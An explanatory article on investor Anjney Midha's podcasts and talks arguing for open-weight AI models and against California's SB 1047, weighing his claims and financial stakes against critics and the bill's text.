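# Anjney Midha's podcasts and talks on open AI models and their regulation

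## Who Anjney Midha is and where he has spoken

Anjney Midha is an investor in artificial intelligence and the founder of AMP PBC, which supplies AI developers with computing power. AMP is a public benefit corporation, a business whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. Midha was previously a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the Silicon Valley venture capital firm also known as a16z. From 2023 to 2025 he argued on podcasts, on panels and at conferences that developers should release AI models openly, that the law should target people who misuse models rather than regulate how models are built, and that countries need AI they control. Throughout that time he or his firm owned part of several companies with a direct interest in those questions, and he often discussed them with the people who ran those companies.

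### Career

Midha comes from India and Singapore and studied at Stanford, where he did machine-learning research as a graduate student in bioinformatics. He dropped out to join the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, where he founded Edge, an early-stage investing team. Casado (2023) gives this account in *Anjney Midha*, a16z's post announcing Midha's hiring. NFX's investor directory dates the Edge years to 2015–2017. Midha next cofounded and ran Ubiquity6, a computer-vision and augmented-reality startup, until the chat company Discord bought it in 2021.

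At Discord, Midha ran the products for outside developers, and two contacts from those years drew him into AI investing. One was a friend, David Holz, who was building the image generator that became Midjourney and, with Midha's help, used Discord as its interface. The other was Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI with several colleagues to start Anthropic. According to *Andreessen Horowitz's Midha on Its Compute Cluster* (Mascarenhas, 2025), Midha advised the Anthropic team every week in 2021 on computing and fundraising, and then put his "life savings" into the company. He later set up a small venture firm, AM Engine, which a16z acquired when it hired him in July 2023.

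At a16z, Midha helped set up Oxygen, a programme under which the firm rents and buys thousands of Nvidia chips, the processors that train and run AI models. The firm offers these chips to its startups, along with cash, in exchange for shares. Midha told Mascarenhas that founders always underestimate how much computing they will need.

Midha made all his public statements up to October 2025 as a general partner at a16z. Late that month he announced his own compute company, AMP. The Information reported that he had told a16z's staff on a Friday, most likely the 24th, that he was setting it up as an outside venture. Fortune (2025) still introduced him as a general partner at a conference in Riyadh days later, and so did a photo caption in *The next ‘golden age’ of AI investment* (Nolan, 2025) on 30 October. By April 2026 interviewers were calling him a former general partner, but he kept ties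 to the firm. Its later biography of him, *Anjney Midha*, lists him as a venture partner with seven board seats.

He also teaches a popular Stanford course, CS 153, on how AI systems work. In an interview with the student paper he once wrote for, he said he spends three days a week at Periodic Labs, a company looking for a room-temperature superconductor (Murawczyk, 2026, *The Spinodal Moment*).

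### Open and closed models

The AI models Midha talks about are very large files of numbers, called weights or parameters. In training, a computer sets the weights by working through an enormous amount of text, images or video and adjusting them a little each time the model predicts badly. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training that suits an existing model to a task or changes how it behaves, and it is often done by someone other than the model's developer.

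Developers count the work of training in FLOP, single arithmetic steps. For language models a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 7 billion weights that reads 2 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10²² FLOP to train. Inference costs far less per use, roughly 2 FLOP per weight for each token, or 14 billion for this model. The training total matters to lawyers as well as engineers, because some legal rules contain a compute threshold: they cover a model once its training has used more than a set number of FLOP.

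An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. Midha usually says "open source" when he means open-weight, although strictly an open-source model must also have open code, a free licence and, by some definitions, information about its training data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models of its time, and can be open or closed.

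A translator who handles patients' medical letters can run a small open-weight model on a laptop with the wifi off, so the letters never leave the room. The translator can also fine-tune the model on ten years of past translations and keep using it after its developer has gone bankrupt. With a closed model, the letters go to the provider's computers, any fine-tuning happens there on the provider's terms, and the provider can alter the model, raise the price or withdraw it. But that control also lets the provider fix a dangerous flaw for everybody overnight, whereas nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have copied.

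### The recordings

Midha was the interviewer in half of his main appearances from 2023 to 2025, so many of the views in them belong to his guests. *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023) was the first of these interviews. A few months later, in *Safety in Numbers* (Midha and Mensch, 2023), he interviewed Arthur Mensch, cofounder of the French developer Mistral, about open models. a16z replayed that conversation the next spring as part of *Open Models (w/ Arthur Mensch) and Video Models (w/ Stefano Ermon)* (Midha, Mensch and Ermon, 2024), and the firm credited the argument about regulation to Mensch in its summary. The founders of Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image models, explained the benefits of open release in a16z's *The Researcher to Founder Journey, and the Power of Open Models* (2024).

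He also chaired a panel on what AI can learn from earlier open-source software, and a16z (2024) used the panel to launch a new podcast. Two further episodes, *Beyond Uncanny Valley* (Midha and Ermon, 2024) and *Beyond Language* (Midha and Song, 2024), are about how video models work. Mensch returned alongside Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, for *Winning the Global AI Race* (Huang, Mensch and Midha, 2025).

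The recordings in which Midha answers questions are better sources for his own opinions. In *California’s Senate Bill 1047* (Midha and Harris, 2024), he and a16z editor Derrick Harris go through SB 1047, a California bill on large AI models. A written version followed, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024). Chartable, a podcast directory, lists an April 2024 episode in which he talks about AI chips. He discussed "sovereign AI", a loose term for AI that a country or company controls itself, in *Sovereign AI* (Midha, Appenzeller and Torenberg, 2025) and as Nathan Labenz's guest on an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, also titled *Sovereign AI*. Journalists have also interviewed him on stage, as in Semafor's *The US ‘must win’ the AI race with China* (2025).

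Most of these outlets belonged to his employer. Even The Cognitive Revolution was part of a podcast network that a16z had recently bought. Labenz told his listeners this, and added that he had sent Midha the questions in advance and let him request cuts, but that no topic was off the table and nothing meaningful was cut. The disclosure was careful, and the episode contains real disagreement. But people on a16z's own programmes had little reason to press one of the firm's partners, and the most serious objections to his views have to come from people who did not take part.

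In 2026 Midha talked mostly about AMP and computing power. He appeared on 20VC in *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), which also covers Europe's efforts to depend less on American technology. He also spoke with Weisenthal and Alloway (2026) on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, in *Anjney Midha's Plan to Radically Lower the Price of Compute*, and appeared in Latent Space's *The Professor of Outputmaxxing* (2026) and on the technology show TBPN.

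| Date | Recording | Midha's role | Other speakers and subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2023 | Amodei and Midha | Host | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, on scaling and safety |
| 11 December 2023 | Midha and Mensch | Host | Arthur Mensch of Mistral, on open models |
| February 2024, released 12 April | a16z open-source panel | Moderator | Jim Zemlin (Linux Foundation), Mitchell Baker (Mozilla), Percy Liang (Stanford and Together AI) |
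| 24 February 2024 | Midha and Ermon | Host | Stefano Ermon of Stanford, on OpenAI's video model Sora |
| 19 April 2024 | a16z episode in Chartable | Guest | AI hardware and inference |
| 6 June 2024 | Midha and Harris | Main speaker | Derrick Harris, on SB 1047 |
| 19 June 2024 | Midha | Interviewee, in writing | SB 1047 |
| 3 July 2024 | Midha and Song | Host | Jiaming Song of Luma AI, on video models |
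| 16 August 2024 | a16z | Host | Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and Patrick Esser of Black Forest Labs |
| 21 March 2025 | Huang and colleagues | Host | Jensen Huang and Arthur Mensch, on national AI strategies |
| 23 April 2025 | Semafor | Interviewee on stage | Reed Albergotti, on competition with China |
| 24 May 2025 | Midha and colleagues | Panellist | Guido Appenzeller and Erik Torenberg, on sovereign AI |
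| June 2025, released 6 August | The Cognitive Revolution | Guest | Nathan Labenz, on sovereign AI |
| October 2025 | Fortune Global Forum, Riyadh | Speaker | China's lead in open models |
| 14 April 2026 | 20VC | Guest | Anthropic's early days and limits on compute |
| 13 June 2026 | Weisenthal and Alloway | Guest | The price of compute |
| 18 June 2026 | Latent Space | Guest | Getting more out of existing chips |
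| 2026 | TBPN | Guest | The thinking behind AMP |
| 8 October 2026 | Murawczyk | Interviewee | His life, teaching and investing |

The June date for The Cognitive Revolution is inferred from Midha's mention of Microsoft's European sovereign cloud as the previous day's news, which puts the recording in mid-June. Podcast listings give 6 August.

### The interview with Dario Amodei

The Amodei interview took place in front of a room of startup founders and has almost nothing to do with openness. Midha began by recalling when Amodei and a cofounder called him about starting a company. Amodei thought they could get by with "like $500". Midha said he could probably find $500,000, and Amodei replied that he meant $500 million.

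Much of what follows concerns scaling laws, which describe how models improve in a regular way as developers increase compute, data and model size together. Midha asked why Amodei was so confident in them, what might stop them over the next two or three years, and whether progress needed a fundamentally new design. Amodei traced his confidence to GPT-2, a 2019 model that translated terribly but had picked up the task from five examples. He thought money was the biggest factor in what came next. The most expensive models then cost about $100 million, and he expected some to cost several billion dollars, perhaps ten billion, in 2025. He explained that if compute grows n-fold, data and model size should each grow by √n, which agrees with the rule of thumb above, since √n × √n = n. A hundred times more compute therefore means a model only ten times larger, so he expected inference to stay affordable.

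Midha then turned to constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for steering a model's behaviour. The model completes a task, another copy of it judges whether the result agrees with a short written list of principles, and training pushes the model towards results that pass. Midha asked Amodei how he dealt with the charge that Anthropic was imposing its own values. Amodei said the company had added as little of its own as it could, drawing on sources such as the UN's declaration on human rights and Apple's terms of service, and was looking into a democratic process for writing constitutions.

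Midha also suggested to Amodei that Anthropic looked paradoxical, since it was scaling models efficiently while urging that scaling not happen very fast. Amodei answered that the best solutions to safety problems nearly always involve AI. He outlined a system of gates, in which a developer must show that a model has certain safety properties before moving up a level in capability, and said Anthropic was working on both regulatory and voluntary versions. When Midha asked about the drawbacks, Amodei warned that requiring fifteen licences and a thousand pages of paperwork would let authoritarian countries get ahead.

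The questions are reasonable, and the one about values is somewhat challenging. But Midha was interviewing the head of a safety-focused lab he had helped fund, and although his opening story places him at its founding, his shares are not mentioned in the published transcript. He did not ask whether Anthropic should release its weights. He also did not object to the gates, although they are conditions on model development, and the following June he campaigned against making such conditions law.

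### His stakes

By September 2025 Midha sat on six boards: Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Luma AI (video models), Sesame AI (voice), LMArena (which ranks models by users' votes) and OpenRouter (which gives customers a single point of access to many developers' models). He later joined a seventh, that of Periodic Labs. He told Mascarenhas that he had put about half a billion dollars into the six companies in 18 months. Mistral received $200 million in a $415 million round in 2023, and Black Forest Labs received about $120 million over two rounds. He said he gets 20 to 25 percent of a company in return, and that without meaningful ownership "I don't get out of bed". Five of the seven conversations he hosted were with people from companies he had backed.

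Midha invested his own money in Anthropic before he joined a16z. Weisenthal and Alloway say he wrote the company's first cheque. The $300 million in the title of the 20VC episode seems too large to be one person's life savings in 2021, and presumably includes later rounds or other people's money.

Midha's holdings are a reason to check his factual claims against people who own no part of these companies, more so for some arguments than for others. They don't show that he is wrong. Investors buy what they already believe in, and Casado described him as a supporter of open source in July 2023, five months before the Mistral episode, though he did so in a hiring announcement, which is promotional.

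His case for openness helps Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which became known for their open-weight releases, and probably OpenRouter, which has more to offer when more developers have models. It works against Anthropic, which sells closed models, because every capable model that customers can download for free gives them a reason to pay Anthropic less. Midha does not seem to expect either side to lose outright. He told Mascarenhas that the market might end up with three frontier language models in closed source and "maybe one or two in open-source", and he had invested in a candidate for each group.

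The argument against regulating models fits his interests more closely, because lighter duties on developers save money for nearly every company he has backed, open or closed. Anthropic again fits less well, because its chief executive had told him that some form of regulatory gate was worth having.

Midha has used Mistral, a company in his own portfolio, as his example of sovereign AI. He told The Cognitive Revolution that large European organisations that want independence are turning to "companies like Mistral" for the technology and for someone to answer for it when it fails. Countries that follow his advice will buy less from American sellers of closed models, including Anthropic. They will also need a lot of computing power, which Midha already offered startups through Oxygen and which has since become his main business. The Information reported that he was trying to raise more than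 $10 billion for AMP, his computing venture.

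## Why Midha thinks AI models should be open

Midha has several reasons for wanting open models, and he and his guests tend not to separate them, although they depend on different facts. For example, he could be right that businesses save money with open models but wrong that outsiders can find the models' faults.

### Cost, speed and control

Midha's commercial argument is that in computing, closed suppliers lead on capability and open source leads on efficiency. Most businesses care about cost, speed and control, so he expects much of their spending to go to open models over time. TBPN Digest's *Anjney Midha on why he backed Mistral's $200M Series A* (2025), a summary of an interview, traces the idea to his time at Discord. The company had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4, which did several jobs well, but privacy law and compliance rules kept Discord's data on its own servers, and no open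 model was good enough to run there. Midha guessed that for every dollar businesses spent on closed prototypes, they would spend ten more on a credible open option.

Mensch explained the engineering side when Midha interviewed him in December 2023. He was an author of DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" paper, which found that developers had been building models too large and training them on too little text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion. By the 6 × N × D rule, training each model took between 5 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. But Chinchilla did better on tests, and it needs a quarter of the computing to produce each token.

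Mistral built small models along these lines, and in the week of the episode it released Mixtral, which reduces computation in another way. Each layer of Mixtral has eight sub-networks, or "experts", and a router picks two of them for each token, so the model uses only about 13 billion of its 47 billion weights per token. Midha and Mensch said it matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, at lower cost and higher speed.

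Closed developers can use both techniques too, so the techniques alone don't favour openness. Openness can lower prices by adding competition, because any cloud company can run Mixtral and undercut the others. The argument that open models give customers more control is stronger. A closed provider can promise by contract to keep a customer's data in a particular place, which might have solved part of Discord's problem, but the customer still can't keep using a model that the provider withdraws. These are reasons for businesses to choose open models, but they don't show that releasing such models benefits anyone else.

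### Building on published work

A broader argument is that AI advances when people can build on what others have published. The usual example is the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, which Google researchers described in a 2017 paper. Adam Chen, who heads the legal team at Black Forest Labs, cited it in a 2026 a16z interview, *Open Models, Measurable Safeguards*. He argued that the field's big advances happened in the open, that closing it would make each later advance more expensive, and that developers should therefore keep releasing both research and models.

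The history is right, but the transformer is an example of open research rather than open weights. Google's researchers published the design, and OpenAI used it for models whose weights it kept private. The example is therefore not an argument against a developer that publishes all its research but releases no weights.

Academic researchers do need the weights themselves, since they can rarely afford to train a large model. Briski writes in *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary* that two speakers at Nvidia's March 2026 developer conference, GTC, raised the problem of research outside the big labs. Mira Murati, who runs Thinking Machines Lab, said the large labs cannot do all the necessary study alone. Hanna Hajishirzi of the nonprofit Ai2 worried that progress was becoming confined to a few closed labs. The evidence for open weights is stronger in image generation, though, because many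 people have built on them there.

### Image and video models

Most image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers mix random noise into a picture and have the network predict the noise. In one standard version

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

where a runs from 1 (the clean picture) down to 0 (pure static). The network practises on the whole range, with a caption for each picture. To make a new picture, it starts from pure static and removes a little of the noise it predicts, again and again, with the user's prompt as the caption.

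Working on every pixel takes a lot of computing. The founders of Black Forest Labs helped invent latent diffusion, which runs diffusion on a compressed version of the picture. According to Summify's *Stanford CS153 Frontier Systems*, Andreas Blattmann, one of the founders, told Midha's Stanford class that the compressed version is visually equivalent but much smaller. In the first Stable Diffusion models, a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels shrinks from 786,432 numbers to 16,384.

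Video is harder. Midha discussed it with Blattmann and his colleague Robin Rombach in a16z's *Text to Video*, recorded soon after they released an open video model at their previous company, Stability AI. According to Product Tapas' *Exploring the Future of Text-to-Video AI Models*, a newsletter summary of the episode, video files are very large and the model has to represent a world that moves. A one-minute clip at 24 frames a second is 1,440 pictures, and a face has to stay the same in all of them. Midha and Ermon discussed Sora, OpenAI's closed model, in February 2024. It could make clips of that length, and they asked whether it relied on explicit 3D modelling or a game engine. Luma trained its own video model on footage that Midha and Song equated to hundreds of trillions of tokens of text.

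Few companies can pay for training on that scale, but many can adapt a model someone else trained. In *Investing in Black Forest Labs* (2024), Midha, Mascorro and colleagues call the base model the "first mile" and the products built on it the "last mile". They report that nine of the ten most downloaded text-to-image models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, derived from Stable Diffusion. The people who made those nine needed its weights, and a paper alone would have been little use to most of them.

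The investors' post gives three reasons for open release: more people will try more uses, outsiders can help improve the models, and researchers can check them for bias. The company's own staff add a reason closer to Midha's Discord story. Ben Brooks, its head of policy, told a16z that developers want to fine-tune a model and run it without sending their data to "an API in California". (An API is the connection through which one program uses another company's service.)

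Black Forest Labs has never released everything. It launched FLUX.1, its first family of models, in August 2024 in three versions with different terms:

| Version | Who can get the weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 pro | Nobody outside the company and its partners | Customers pay to use it through an API |
| FLUX.1 dev | Anyone | Free for non-commercial use; businesses that build on it need a paid licence |
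| FLUX.1 schnell | Anyone | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use |

The best version was closed, and the most freely licensed, *schnell* (German for "fast"), was built for speed. The investors had written that the company would release "core models with permissive licenses", which describes schnell much better than dev. Still, the arrangement makes business sense because the free models attract developers, some of whom later pay for a licence or for the better model.

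FLUX.2 followed in November 2025 with a similar split. The company sells access to the top versions, lets anyone download a large dev model for non-commercial use, and releases its smallest model under the Apache licence. Its open-weight models have passed 50 million downloads on Hugging Face. This mix of open and closed models fits Rombach's statement at GTC that all the frontiers of AI work "should have some open component".

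### Safety in numbers

Midha's December 2023 episode with Mensch takes its title from an argument about safety. Any single team will miss some faults in what it builds. If the work is open, many more people will look at it and find and repair faults the team missed, so open models should end up safer. Midha and two colleagues made this argument in a16z's *Investing in Mistral*. The post lists Linux and other open software that runs most modern computing, says no single team can "catch every bug", and adds that "AI is no different".

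The idea is much older than Mistral. Eric Raymond, a programmer, made it famous in the 1990s with his essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*. Raymond had watched volunteers build Linux in what looked like a "babbling bazaar", and tried the same method on his own project. The essay's best-known line is "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Mensch applied the principle to AI in the episode, and also signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which calls openness "an antidote, not a poison" for AI safety. Its signatories said they disagreed about how open-source AI should be released. Despite its title, the episode spends little time on the objections. VoiceRank's chapter list shows less than two and a half minutes on safety concerns and eight on advice to policymakers.

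The principle has exceptions even in software. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the open-source code that protected much of the web's traffic, went unnoticed for two years, until 2014. The principle is also harder to apply to a model than to a program.

People disagree about what "open" means for an AI model. Midha put the question to three veterans of open source in February 2024, and *Making the Most of Open Source AI*, the highlights a16z published, records different answers. Mitchell Baker of Mozilla recalled that open-source programmers had fought bitterly over licences but at least had an accepted definition of the term. She wanted AI developers to agree on a spectrum, with "full open" at one end and recognised stages in between. Jim Zemlin of the Linux Foundation considered openness layer by layer, because a model can be open while a few companies control the chips or the data underneath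 it. He wanted policymakers to learn where those concentrations are. Percy Liang of Stanford was more concerned with what regulators should do about open models, and had no doubt that people could misuse them.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Mixtral does not meet this newer definition, which requires a detailed description of the training data but not the data themselves.

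These distinctions matter for finding faults. Anyone with an ordinary computer can rebuild a program from its source code, but a model's weights are only the result of training. Debian, a volunteer project that distributes Linux, aims to be able to rebuild everything it ships, and in the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 5* a Debian contributor says that being unable to do this with neural networks is "a real problem". Rebuilding a large model takes the training data, which developers seldom release, and more computing power than volunteers have.

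People also can't read weights the way a programmer reads code. A programmer can point to the line that causes a bug, but a model's tendency to give bad medical advice is spread over billions of numbers, and researchers are only beginning to work out what parts of a network do. Outsiders mostly test the model's behaviour, which they can also do with a closed model, within the limits its provider sets. Open weights still improve their work, because researchers can examine the model's internal workings, run as many tests as they can afford, and repeat an old test on exactly the same model years later.

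The argument that open models benefit from having many people work on them holds up fairly well for finding faults but poorly for fixing them. When someone fixes a bug in Linux, the fix goes into the shared version that everybody uses. Someone who finds a fault in an open model can fine-tune it away in their own copy, but the developer has no simple way to merge that copy with everyone else's improvements.

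Ian Webster, Midha's guest on a16z's *Securing AI by Democratizing Red Teams*, made a version of the argument that avoids some of these problems. He objected to leaving safety to the large labs and called for open-source tools that any company could use to look for dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Those tools are ordinary software, so many people can actually read and repair them. But they also work on closed models, so this is more an argument for open testing than for open weights.

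### Trust

At GTC in March 2026, Midha made a shorter case. "You're delegating trust," he said, and "it's much easier to trust an open system". Briski connects the remark with AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a user's behalf. Spelled out, the argument is that users cannot check every step of such a task, so they have to trust the system. An open system gives them better grounds for trust because they can inspect and control it.

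The argument is convincing about some kinds of trust. Someone who runs an open model on their own machine, like the translator with the patients' letters, knows where the data are and that nobody will swap the model overnight. But they can't know just from having the weights whether the agent will do the job properly. Brooks gives the awkward example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose open-weight models rival the best-known American ones in popularity but would not discuss Taiwan or the Uyghurs. Users found this out by asking the models, which they could also have done with a closed model.

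Jensen Huang, who chaired the session, said, "Proprietary versus open is not a thing. It's proprietary and open." His company sells chips to developers of both kinds of model. Midha's remark is also best read as a claim about where open models have an advantage, since he has never said that closed models deserve no trust.

### Released weights cannot be recalled

The most serious objection to all these arguments is that a company cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week copies were circulating publicly. When a model's dangers are uncertain, a company therefore has a reason to wait, since it can still publish the weights later.

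Old copies of faulty software also stay in circulation, but their users want to update because the flaw puts them at risk. When a model's flaw is that it helps people do harm, the users who want to do harm have no reason to update.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can weaken that refusal through further training. *The open weight dilemma*, a 2026 talk at the developers' conference FOSDEM, says that a model's safety "evaporates" when the model is downloaded. Black Forest Labs does not dispute the problem. Brooks told a16z that people with enough data, computing power and expertise can start to undo a model's safeguards, and that a faulty model is very difficult to withdraw. Neither of Midha's investment posts discusses this. The Mistral post says that open communities build safer software, but a few paragraphs later it lists "less restrictive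 filtering" among the strengths of the company's models.

Black Forest Labs has tried to show that safeguards are worth having anyway. It and an outside partner tested FLUX.2 before release for two kinds of illegal sexual imagery, and compared the results with those for its earlier models and other companies' open-weight models. The company reported that FLUX.2 had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other leading open-weight image models, and that safeguards added after the main training had removed up to 98 percent of FLUX.2's vulnerabilities. These figures are the company's own and describe the model as released. Brooks said only that "we think" the safeguards also make malicious modification harder. He added that standard filters in APIs and applications can nearly eliminate the remaining risk, but anyone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave those filters out.

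Defenders of openness reply that critics should measure how much risk a model adds to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and earlier models. Liang made this argument on Midha's panel. He accepted that a determined user would probably learn something about biological weapons from Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model. But he said the user might find the same information elsewhere, and would still have to make the weapon. He saw no sense in withdrawing Llama 2 on those grounds, and thought rules might do more good further downstream.

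This is the right comparison, and it was probably decisive for Llama 2, but it does not favour openness in every case. Brooks, who uses the same standard, concedes that AI adds "meaningful" risk over the baseline in some areas, including visual AI. The baseline also rises with each release. If every new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each can pass the test while the total danger grows a great deal. Developers also have to estimate the added risk before release, without knowing what people will have learned to do with the weights two years later.

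Elizabeth Seger, a researcher who led a large report on the risks and benefits of sharing models and discussed it with Filan (2023), takes a position between the two camps. In Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, she considers when the harms of releasing weights might outweigh the benefits. The answer can therefore differ from model to model. The benefits may easily outweigh the harms for an image generator that fits on a home computer, but not for a frontier model with advanced biological knowledge.

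## Regulating misuse instead of models: his case against California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers test the largest AI models for catastrophic risks. The Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. Two weeks later Midha went on his firm's podcast, called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" and asked listeners to help stop it. Whether his objections hold depends on what the bill required, which Wiener changed twice during the debate.

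### What the bill required

Wiener made the first big changes on 5 June, the day before a16z published the podcast. In that version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and the computing cost more than $100 million. No model at the time was that large. The developer of such a model had to protect it from theft, be able to shut down the copies it controlled, and write a safety protocol that set out its tests and what results would pass. It could not train or release the model if there was still an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks or from crimes the model committed on its own, or something comparably grave.

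A developer could avoid most of these duties by giving "reasonable assurance" that its model would not come close to having such capabilities. Otherwise a senior executive had to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying.

The California Legislature passed a softer version at the end of August:

| | Senate version, May | Amended version, 5 June | Final version, August |
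|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ FLOP, or likely to perform as well as a 10²⁶ FLOP model from 2024 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million of computing | The same, but a state agency updates the FLOP figure yearly from 2027 |
| Standard | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, to be exempt | "Reasonable assurance" that there is none, to be exempt | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk, with no exemption |
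| When someone who fine-tunes the model takes over responsibility | Never | Above 25 percent of the original training compute | At 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, if it costs over $10 million |
| Checks | Yearly certification under penalty of perjury | The same | Yearly outside audit and a signed statement, without the perjury clause |

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Like Midha, Newsom (2024) disliked the threshold and wanted the law to consider how people use a system. But he worried that the bill would miss small, specialised models that might be just as dangerous as large ones. He also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted".

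### Thresholds and costs

Midha compared training compute to the steel in a car. From the steel, you can learn whether you have a truck or a sedan, but little about what it can do. He thought any fixed figure for compute would soon be obsolete. His interviewer offered Apple's Macintosh G4 as a parallel, a desktop computer from the 1990s with enough computing power for the bill to treat it as a national security threat. Midha called this "a great historical example".

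It is a mistake. The G4 could do roughly a billion FLOP per second, which is a speed, while the bill's 10²⁶ FLOP is the total for a whole training run. At the G4's speed that run would take

10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 10⁹ FLOP per second = 10¹⁷ seconds, or about 3 billion years.

The comparison is based on real events. US export controls at the time restricted sales of computers above a certain speed, the G4 exceeded that limit, and the government raised it within months. Thresholds can become outdated, but this one did because ordinary computers became faster, and a faster computer does not change the number of operations in a training run.

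Midha's argument about efficiency is also mistaken, because a fixed threshold covers more models when developers do bigger training runs, not when they do more efficient ones. He said that better algorithms would soon allow much smaller training runs to match a 10²⁶ FLOP model, so the threshold would "quickly expand" to cover small developers. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computing to reach the same capability. If a model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2024, an equally capable one would take 4 × 10²⁵ in 2025, and the law would not cover it.

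His argument does work against the May version of the bill, which also covered any model that performed like a 10²⁶ FLOP model from 2024. Each gain in efficiency would have brought more developers under that clause. Wiener deleted the clause on 5 June, but Midha still made the argument in the written Q&A two weeks later, where he also discussed the new $100 million test.

That test would have made the law narrower as computing got cheaper. In mid-2024, 10²⁶ FLOP cost roughly $100 million. If the price halved, a developer could do 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the law applied. The journalist Timothy B. Lee noted in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* that this might eventually leave the bill "toothless".

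Midha said the cost test had the same basic flaw as the FLOP threshold, and that nobody knew whether to count data, salaries, earlier training runs, human feedback, or the cost of a base model that someone else trained. The June text settles most of this by having developers make a reasonable estimate of computing costs alone, at average cloud prices. The text is less clear about earlier runs, which could have mattered to a company near the threshold but not to a startup spending $5 million.

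### Proof and liability

Midha said developers would have to prove that nobody could possibly use their models for the listed harms, and asked how anyone can prove a negative. The June text required only reasonable assurance, which it said "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". A developer who claimed the exemption by honest mistake would still be in compliance if they reported the error and stopped running the model. A developer who could not claim the exemption could still train the model under a safety protocol.

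He had a stronger case when he called the duties vague. To get the exemption before training a model, a developer had to predict what the model would be able to do, even after outside experts had modified it. Andrew Ng, a well-known machine-learning researcher, said at an event with Wiener that he would have a hard time knowing how to comply. But the August standard, "reasonable care", is one that courts already use in negligence cases.

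Midha also warned that no rational founder would "risk jail time" to advance AI. Nathan Calvin, who helped shape the bill at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, answered this concern on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that perjury requires a deliberate lie, and the bill no longer contained the perjury clause by then. Wiener was angrier, and in *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024) he accused some people at a16z of falsely telling developers that the bill would send them to prison.

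Midha's best objection was about other people's modifications, though he overstated it. He compared the bill to holding carmakers liable for every accident in which the driver had modified the car. Calvin replied that the bill did not create strict liability, under which a developer pays for any harm its model causes. It required developers to take reasonable care, much as an engine maker must if it could have chosen a design that does not explode. The final bill also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. On Midha's panel, Percy Liang had asked for this comparison with other sources.

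The rules on fine-tuning gave open developers less protection than they seem to. A quarter of 10²⁶ FLOP, or 2.5 × 10²⁵, is on the scale of GPT-4's entire training, and removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. The original developer would therefore have remained responsible for nearly every modification people make, including the most worrying ones. The August wording is unclear on this point. Its definition of a derivative, read literally, leaves out fine-tuning that costs less than $10 million, but 80,000 Hours took the bill to mean that the original developer is responsible for those models.

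Lee applied this to Meta, whose largest open model, Llama 3.1, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The bill did not cover that model, but its successor could easily pass the 10²⁶ threshold. Meta could not stop other people from fine-tuning away the safeguards, and it was unclear whether a court would weigh a model's benefits, such as finding security holes before attackers do, against the damage from one big cyberattack. Cautious lawyers would probably tell the company to keep the weights private. Lee concluded that the bill could discourage large open-weight releases, even after Wiener's amendments.

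Some supporters accepted that, including the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who told Lee that if the bill stopped a release, it should have been stopped. His argument is reasonable for a model that makes it easy to attack a power grid, but it assumes that developers and their lawyers can tell which models those are.

Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer", which goes well beyond defeating the bill. Wiener and Calvin pointed out that people can already sue developers under ordinary law, so Midha's proposal, taken literally, would remove a responsibility that AI companies have today.

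### Who would have gained

Midha called the bill a regressive tax because large companies, unlike small ones, have lawyers and lobbyists to shape the definitions. Wiener thought it odd to speak of regulatory capture when Google and Meta opposed the bill. Calvin estimated that compliance would add a single-digit percentage to a model's training cost, which a company spending $100 million on one model can afford. Of the companies Midha had backed, only Anthropic, and perhaps later Mistral, seemed likely to spend that much.

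Startups could still have suffered indirectly, since many build on weights that Meta gives away. Calvin agreed this was a fair concern, but replied that people could keep using every existing model and the best open model below the threshold would keep improving.

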